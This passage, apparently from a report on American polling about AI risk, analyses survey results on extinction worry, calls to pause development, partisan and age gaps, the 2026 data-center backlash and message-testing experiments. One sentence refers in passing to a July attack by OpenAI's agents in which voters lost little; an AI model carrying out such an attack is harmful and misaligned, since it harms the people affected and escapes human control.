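In the same poll, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. At least about 6% of respondents therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative, and those two answers are hard to reconcile.

### One question since 2023

Comparing different polls can't show whether worry is growing, but YouGov has repeatedly asked the same question about whether AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults. The value for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and those for 2025 from YouGov (2025). The second row gives the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

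| | April 2023 | Nov. 2023 | Dec. 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about the end of the human race | 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect negative effects on society | – | – | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |

Worry about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, rose again in the first half of 2025, and by April 2026 was roughly back to its April 2023 level. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, as were 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. The national figure has therefore probably risen since April 2026, and should now be above 45% unless moderates have become much less worried.

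The first value may be slightly too high as a baseline. YouGov notes that the extinction question came third in a three-question poll. An earlier question had told respondents about the technology leaders who had just signed the pause letter, which may have made the danger seem more credible. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, the extinction question was number 30, after others about deepfakes, weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force. YouGov kept the wording the same, but the earlier questions had respondents thinking about different topics.

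Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) contains a second long series, on how Americans feel about AI's growing role in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Only 9% are now more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

So people did not come to like AI more in 2023 and 2024, when worry about extinction was falling. Perhaps extinction seemed less urgent once the headlines about the pause letter had faded, while more ordinary complaints remained. When worry about extinction rose again in 2025, expectations about society also worsened, by 13 points in about six months. Quinnipiac's measure of perceived harm in daily life rose too, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Campaigners who credit the 2025 rise in worry about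 extinction to their warnings would have to explain why opinion of AI worsened so broadly.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article on the warnings of September 2026, describes growing worry in Britain. This seems to match the American trend, but worry about AI's impact covers much more than worry about extinction.

### How much sampling can explain

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which many readers take as a measure of how wrong a poll could be. It covers only the error that comes from interviewing some people instead of everyone. YouGov's April 2026 survey of 1,099 people gives enough detail to work it out. For a simple random sample and a result near 50%, the formula is:

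margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,099) ≈ 0.0296, or about 3 points

The 1.96 means that 95% of such samples would land within the margin of the true figure. But YouGov also weights its respondents, so that a member of an underrepresented group counts for more than one person and a member of an overrepresented group for less. In this survey, individual weights ran from about 0.05 to 5. Relying heavily on a few people makes the result less stable. The usual correction, called the design effect, is one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, when the weights average one:

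design effect = 1 + 0.809² ≈ 1.65

corrected margin = 0.0296 × √1.65 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

This matches the margin that YouGov published. The 1,099 respondents gave about as much precision as 660 randomly chosen people would have. If sampling were the only source of error, the true share of people who are concerned would probably lie between 41% and 49%.

The margin for a difference between two polls of this size is larger, at about 5.4 points (√(3.8² + 3.8²)). By that standard, the fall from 46% to 36% was real, especially because the first poll was so large. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 barely exceeds the margin, and the change from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. The gap between *The Argument*'s 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% is 46 points, more than eight times the margin, so sampling can explain only a small part of it.

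The formula also assumes that pollsters choose people at random, but YouGov's respondents volunteered for its online panel. The weights can correct for their age or vote but not for an unusual interest in technology. Other pollsters start from random samples. For a May 2026 survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call landlines and cell phones. But most people decline to take part in such surveys. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4% and cautions that sampling error is "only one of many potential sources of error". Fox News tells readers of its polls that question wording and order can also influence results.

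### Which changes of wording matter

Some changes of wording have little effect. In April 2023, YouGov divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group read only the question, the second also read about the pause's supporters, and the third read about both supporters and opponents. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%, respectively. The differences were small, even though critics had expected the original question, which mentioned only supporters, to inflate the result.

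Changing what respondents have to do makes a much bigger difference. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. But when Americans in another survey had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When researchers in Britain asked people to name three causes without giving them a list, about 9% mentioned AI.

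These results are compatible because people can be concerned about many dangers but can choose only one as the most likely. YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. A campaigner can therefore truthfully report that nearly half the public worries about extinction from AI, and a sceptic that hardly anyone considers it the main danger.

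Naming a danger may also make it easier to imagine. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45% who were concerned in April 2026 that AI would. The four-point gap could be chance, but "a technology" includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the first figure ought to be clearly higher.

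Definitions also seem to affect the answers. In the autumn of 2025, 49% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. A few weeks later, 61% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Respondents who had just read a description of superhuman AI may have assumed it was coming and considered only when.

The two questions about concern, YouGov's in April 2026 and Quinnipiac's in September, are the most similar pair, but their results differ by 28 points. Excluding "not sure" responses raises YouGov's figure from 45% to about 54%, so that option may account for roughly a third of the gap. The milder phrase "could potentially threaten", live interviewers and five months of alarming news could each explain some of the rest. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask each half of a randomly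 split sample a different version.

### Fear of AI, or of the people using it

Polls about control produce some of the highest figures, partly because the word covers so much. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than expected it to destroy humanity. That wording closely matches the warning that AI will escape human control, which some people evidently accept without expecting extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 80% of those who rated the item were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", a broader worry that need not involve superintelligence.

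The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and agents for 33%. The 33% leaves out people who feared both but did not choose agents. There were presumably many of them, since at least 40% of the sample were concerned that AI systems could threaten human survival but did not choose agents as the greater worry.

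The result still matters for the warnings, because making AI obedient would not reassure people who mainly fear whoever gives the orders. The Demand Progress poll can't separate that fear from the fear of AI acting on its own, because its question mentioned both developing weapons and blackmailing users. Someone who said yes might have been thinking of a terrorist using AI or of a chatbot acting without orders.

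None of these polls included a direct question about whether people expect to become insignificant. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which respondents rated reasons not to develop advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. This suggests that Americans find the prospect of insignificance worrying when someone raises it. But a campaign organisation wrote the list, so the result doesn't show how many would have thought of this concern themselves.

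### Slow down or stop

Most Americans want AI development to be more cautious, and poll results are far more consistent on this than on extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The Quinnipiac University Poll used a better question than most because it mentioned a drawback. In that poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

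The polls disagree about how many people want to stop AI development altogether, and the answer options explain much of the difference. When Quinnipiac offered four possible speeds, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Express Tribune reports that when *Politico* offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% wanted to continue. People who preferred a slowdown had to choose one of these or neither, and some probably chose the pause.

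*Politico* also attached a reason to each answer. The pause was for people who thought AI was already "good enough", and continued development was for those who expected significant benefits. This makes a pause sound as if it would have little downside, since someone happy with today's chatbots would lose nothing, even though the wording seems fair to both sides. The result might have been different if the question had mentioned that a pause could delay a cure for cancer by ten years.

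The Future of Life Institute reports the highest support for stopping. In its survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The phrase "until proven safe" makes the pause easy to support, because the alternative appears to be building something unsafe. Respondents might have hesitated if the question had added that nobody knows how to prove that advanced AI is safe, so the pause could last for decades.

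Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full version of the survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with YouGov's 3.8. The smaller margin doesn't account for the effect of the phrase "proven safe" or of reading the sponsor's descriptions first. The survey is good evidence that most Americans reject an unrestricted race to build superhuman AI, since hardly any chose the fastest option, but weaker evidence that 64% would support a particular moratorium after opponents had explained its drawbacks.

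The sponsor's results were less one-sided when the same survey asked about "expert-level" AI. Only 17% said nobody should ever develop it, while another 40% wanted a halt until somebody proves it safe and controllable. Most people who favour stopping therefore seem to want a conditional halt. Quinnipiac's option to stop was also conditional, so the 30% who chose it do not necessarily favour a permanent ban.

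Support for a pause also predates the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, when hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of AI agents, YouGov asked a plainly worded question and found 58% in favour. That question described a six-month pause on only some kinds of AI development, whereas the newer ones mostly describe a halt with no fixed end. Because the question has changed so much, these polls can't show whether support for stopping has grown.

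## Who worries, and whether worry becomes a political priority

In the summer of 2023, similar shares of Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a YouGov poll of registered voters reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Three years later the two sides are further apart. In YouGov's polling series, concern about AI ending the human race has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and barely changed among conservatives.

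### Whether the parties are moving apart

Other pollsters mostly agree about the direction of the change but not about its size. The table shows the percentage of people who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew counts independents under the party they lean towards.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
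| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

Republicans were the more worried party until 2024, and Democrats have since overtaken them. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern has risen from 45% to 63% since 2023, and conservative Republicans, whose concern has fallen by 14 points. Moderates in both parties have hardly changed. In YouGov's polls, however, conservatives did not become less worried, perhaps because people can get used to AI in daily life and still fear what a later system might do.

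The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share among Republicans rose from 45% to 56%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, gives weaker evidence of a partisan gap. In the survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points for groups of this size, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. The gap was slightly larger in the previous wave, in February and March (45% and 38%).

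Three more polls show how much the gap depends on the question. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down *Politico*'s September survey by how people voted in 2024. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is from the same month. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports a post-election survey in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey.

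| Question, 2026 | Democrats, liberals or left | Republicans, conservatives or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Pause AI development (Blaze Media) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Blaze Media) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
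| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Concerned about misleading AI-made political content (WSHU) | 69% | Over 75% | At least 6 the other way |

Annenberg and Rutgers both asked about regulation, but the partisan gap in one poll is more than four times the gap in the other. Republicans can support strict regulation without criticising a Republican administration, as they would by saying the government has done too little. Some of the partisan difference in these polls therefore probably reflects views of Donald Trump rather than views of AI.

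Partisanship about AI seems to be growing, and Trump is an obvious possible cause. People who follow politics often adopt the views of leaders they already support when an issue is unfamiliar. Trump rejects a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. The influence of these leaders would explain why moderates changed least. The timing of Trump's return to office fits the Democrats well, since their concern in Pew's series started rising again only after 2024. It fits the Republicans less well, because their concern has fallen ten points since 2023, and four of those points were lost by 2024, before he returned.

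Democrats may also have found new reasons to dislike AI. In an Associated Press poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. Someone who resents AI for its use of water and electricity may also be more pessimistic when asked about extinction. Some people may also have changed their party rather than their opinion of AI. To rule that out, a pollster would have to question the same people over several years.

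The warnings have support on both the left and the right. Sanders and Steve Bannon both headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington in September 2026, and majorities of both parties in the Rutgers survey want strict regulation.

### Age, sex, income and use

Concern about AI has grown fastest among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of people under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up from 42% in 2023. Among those aged 50 to 64, the figure fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% two years earlier.

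It is less clear whether the young are now the most worried. People over 64 are still slightly more concerned than the under-30s in Pew's survey (59%), but in Annenberg's summer survey only 30% of people over 64 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 47% of the under-30s. Retired people may find AI in daily life unsettling without having a career to lose to it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of those aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours, compared with only 8% of those over 64. None of these questions were about extinction, so the answers show who is uneasy about AI in general.

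People who use AI a lot are less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried, almost the same as the 50% of all respondents.

Knowledge about AI is harder to assess because pollsters usually let people rate their own. In the late 2024 YouGov poll that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. But self-ratings may mostly measure confidence. The Rutgers researchers found that 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of the whole sample. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, however, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample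 48%.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the most detailed attempt to predict who worries. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online, who read descriptions of 16 concerns about AI and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The researchers then tried to predict people's average scores from 12 characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, social class, religiosity and political views.

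Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more worried. Income, class, education, age and self-rated knowledge made no clear difference. Together, all 12 characteristics explained 8% of the variance in worry scores. Predicting each person's score from these characteristics would produce errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the average for everybody (1 − √0.92). In a sample of this size, 12 irrelevant characteristics would explain about 3% of the variance by chance, on average.

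In Clearer Thinking's regression, political views had no significant effect on overall worry, which seems to contradict the party gap. The regression included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes it harder to detect an effect of any one of them. But conservatism was also nearly unrelated to most of the 16 individual concerns, except that conservatives worried a little less about inequality and discrimination. The timing of the study probably explains more of the discrepancy. The parties were nearly level in Pew's 2025 survey, at 50% and 51%, so Clearer Thinking measured opinion roughly when one party was overtaking the other.

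The table gives the 16 concerns in order of average worry.

| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
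| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

Only the top three concerns and the bottom one clearly stand apart from the rest. Ceding control, which is close to gradual disempowerment, ranked six places above superintelligence, but that difference could be chance. Superintelligence's place among plagiarism and low-quality content is more striking, because its description mentioned "the end of all life on earth". The top two concerns are already happening to people. Participants may have thought superintelligence unlikely, or they may have found it easier to worry about a scam they could picture.

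### Why people who expect extinction rank other issues first

Researchers use the term "salience" for how important people consider an issue compared with others. AI's salience is low even among people who expect the worst from it. In *The Argument*'s June 2026 poll of registered voters, reported by Jain, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

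That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top issues. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else who ranked AI that highly (4% of voters out of the remaining 73%). These numbers are small and rounded, so the two shares may be the same. Expecting extinction apparently did little or nothing to make voters treat AI as a priority, and most of those who ranked it highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

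There are at least five possible explanations, and a pollster could test each with a further question.

| Explanation | Question to ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief when it counts | Have you changed your savings, career or family plans because of AI? | Hardly anyone who expects extinction has |
| Careless answers | The same question about extinction, a month later | Many people switch |
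| Distance in time | By what year do you expect extinction? | People who give an early date rank AI much higher |
| Helplessness | Could the government prevent it? | People who say yes rank AI higher |
| Rival problems | How important is AI to you, whatever else matters? | Many call it very important |

Careless answers are probably part of it, since many respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov poll agreed with predictions that are hard to reconcile. But opinions about AI do show some consistency over time. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Nobody has published a similar figure for views on extinction, which people have probably thought about less.

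*The Argument*'s staff favour the explanation that voters don't yet see the danger in their own lives. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The Clearer Thinking study fits this explanation, as 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A belief that advanced AI is far off is unlikely to explain AI's low priority by itself, since about half of the respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI within five years.

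Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until afterward. By this analogy, a disaster could make AI a leading issue within weeks. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was a small test of that idea, but most voters lost nothing in it.

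Of these explanations, helplessness has the least evidence for or against it. A voter who thinks nobody can stop AI has no reason to choose a candidate because of it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters were angry that the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control". That sounds like helplessness, but about much more than AI.

### One issue or many

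In an October 2026 NBC News poll, shortly before the midterm elections, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

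The 3% and the 56% are compatible, since a voter can name only one top issue but can call several major. A voter who cares most about prices might count data centers as part of that problem because she blames them for her electricity bill. This supports the rival-problems explanation, at least for data centers. The 56% is probably too high as a measure of what decided votes, because people tend to attach some importance to whatever an interviewer asks about.

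A poll can also rank issues without offering AI as an answer. Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists CNN's results for the most important issue as the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so AI was presumably not an option.

None of these measurements suggests that the alarm of September 2026 turned AI into a leading issue. They don't rule out a modest rise, because nobody repeated *The Argument*'s question in the autumn.

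### What voters did about it

Few people have acted on a fear of extinction. The 27% of registered voters in *The Argument*'s poll would amount to more than 40 million people. Signing the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires only a name, yet it had almost 65,000 signatures soon after its release, or fewer than one for every 4,000 American adults even if every signatory was American. People who never heard of the statement had no chance to sign it, but the gap is still enormous. Protests outside AI companies have drawn committed people but have not become a mass movement.

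Opposition to data centers did become a political priority. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local contests over data center measures, and the side opposing development won 40. By Mills's breakdown, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, had launched with about $100 million, but groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

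It's harder to say how much data centers helped the Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but Climate Power, an advocacy group, released the figure. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences. Opposition to data centers may have moved some votes, but some voters who disliked Trump may equally have turned against data centers because he praised them.

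Two other findings suggest that data centers had a limited effect on the elections. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had adopted the same position or because candidates in difficult races were more eager to try it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll in which most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but voted Republican anyway. The economy was the top issue, and 62% of voters in CNN's exit poll disapproved of the president, which makes it hard to believe an investment analyst's claim, quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

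Very little of the vote can have been about losing control of AI. In the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, 65% of respondents opposed data centers in their community, and the researchers asked respondents to give their reasons in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
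| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Any fear of losing control would fall either under distrust of AI or among the answers the article leaves out. One person who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the campaigners' warning, but others in that group may have distrusted the companies for different reasons.

Annenberg's repeated interviews, mostly with the same people, provide stronger evidence that growing fear of AI did not cause the backlash against data centers. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly calls extinction and data centers "two distinct channels of opposition". The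 two are not completely separate, since CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were more opposed to data centers.

Fear of becoming unnecessary seems to have mattered more than fear of a takeover. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a skill that AI would then make worthless. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centers represented voters' "fear and angst" about "being replaced by AI". He would like this to be true, but the focus groups are consistent with his view. These voters worried about their own work and bills. As far as anyone reported, few of them mentioned the larger claim that people in general would stop mattering to the state.

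### Warnings from people nobody trusts

Most Americans have little or no trust in the executives who warn about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Trust in businesses in general is also low. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and only 20% of adults under 30 did.

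Distrust of an AI company can make people more worried, because a careless company is more likely to build something dangerous. It can also make them discount the company's warnings, if they think its leaders would give them even if there were no danger. The invented listeners below show how these effects combine. Each thinks an executive would be 80% likely to issue a warning if AI were very dangerous. They differ in how dangerous they thought AI was before the warning, and in how likely they think a warning would be if AI were not very dangerous.

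| Listener's view of the company | Chance of great danger, before | Chance of a warning without great danger | Chance of great danger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Careless but honest | 35% | 20% | 68% |
| Careless and dishonest | 35% | 60% | 42% |

For the last listener, the calculation is (0.35 × 0.8) / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42. He was more worried than the trusting listener before the warning but is less worried than she is after it, because he learned so little from it. The listener who considers the company careless but honest ends up the most alarmed. Quinnipiac's question did not distinguish between these kinds of distrust, so its 74% can't show whether an executive's warning will frighten or bore people.

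The public seems to believe executives about some dangers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that their warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties, according to Mills. It is easy to believe that AI will replace workers when the prediction comes from someone who sells it to employers, but stranger to hear that it will kill everyone from someone who continues to build it. This doubt applies less to Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity.

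Trust also differs by party. Republicans are the most trusting group in Gallup's survey, but their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. In the Rutgers survey, Republicans' confidence in AI itself had risen since late 2024. The surveys asked different questions over different periods, but some Republicans may be gaining confidence in the technology while losing trust in the companies that use it.

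People who distrust a company's leaders can still support the safeguards those leaders request if someone else enforces them. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted independent safety standards. People would probably be more suspicious of a law that the industry helped write. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, summed up what he hears from some AI leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

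## Experiments on which messages change minds

Listeners who distrust AI executives may still believe a warning from someone else or about a different danger. Polls are a poor guide to which warnings would work, because they mostly record opinions people already hold. Several groups of researchers have instead given people messages about AI and measured the response, using four quite different designs. Some of these researchers are campaigners who hope to make the public more alarmed or more active, though one organisation counts a drop in fear of extinction as a success.

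### What each design can show

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics and fear of technology. If the people who read a warning end up more worried than those who read something else, and the gap is too large to be luck, the warning very probably caused it.

Other researchers survey the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group, so they cannot tell how much of any change the message caused. Suppose an audience puts the chance of an AI disaster at 40% before a talk and 50% after it. The talk may have caused some of the rise, but people may also have thought harder the second time or wanted to please the speaker. If another audience, randomly chosen from the same crowd, heard a talk about gardening and went from 40% to 43%, the AI talk would account for about seven points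 of the rise.

In a message ranking, people compare messages with each other. Researchers learn which ones people prefer, but the top-ranked message may change fewer minds than the lowest-ranked one.

In a dial test, a small group listens to a script while each person turns a dial up or down to rate it, and the group usually discusses it afterwards. This works well for finding the sentence at which listeners start to dislike a script, but poorly for estimating how a whole country would react, because the groups are small and participants influence each other. *UK Compass* reports that in a British dial test of five AI policy messages, the strongest named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. These features are close to Entman's four elements of a frame, but with only five messages, other differences between them may explain the result.

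### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues ranked 18 short messages about AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They want a public movement for AI regulation and take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But Seismic's earlier research had already suggested focusing on everyday concerns, and the ranking supports that strategy.

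An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. It aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4/18).

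The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract how often people call a message worst from how often they call it best, so a message called best in 35% of its appearances and worst in 15% gets 20 points. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all the messages must average zero. Some theme therefore has to score below zero even if all 18 messages would move people to act. The format also makes people choose between dangers, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the distraction argument suggest that people can worry about several at once.

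Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well and varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The paper's abstract and a summary page, the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, nevertheless both describe it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

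Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, which described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better extinction messages might also have narrowed the gap, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

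Although jobs ranked first, talking about them may not get people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. They also talked about respect and being replaceable, so some of them may have feared insignificance as much as a lost wage. None of the six themes was specifically about human insignificance.

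### Three explanations for the failure of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. Mortality avoidance is the tendency to push away reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend the views they already hold, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract people's attention but then lead them to reject the message. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which would make a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember and engage with whatever touches one's own life, which would make an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through, less engaging than job loss, which most people can imagine.

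Mortality avoidance does not explain the ranking well. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as forcefully as an AI takeover does, yet messages about these weapons did better. Messages about children did better still, even though focus group participants discussing that topic kept mentioning the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. The theory may be mainly about one's own death, which might explain the result for children but not the one for weapons.

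The same problem arises with *The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war that the paper cites as a success. Trippenbach and colleagues say it worked because many viewers could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation fits the self-reference effect but conflicts with mortality avoidance, which should have made viewers turn away from a film about mass death.

Researchers cannot use a ranking like this one to test whether exponential growth bias makes warnings less persuasive. They would have to teach half the participants how doubling works and see whether warnings then persuaded that half more than the rest. Many Americans already expect superhuman AI within a few years, so disbelief in rapid progress may not be the main obstacle to persuasion.

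The self-reference effect fits the results best, since jobs and children are part of many people's own lives. But people aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably stopped working, were among those who responded most strongly to the messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the theme of children second. Clearer Thinking's participants also worried far more often about society than about themselves. People seem to respond to harm they can picture happening to somebody, not necessarily to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three barriers affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

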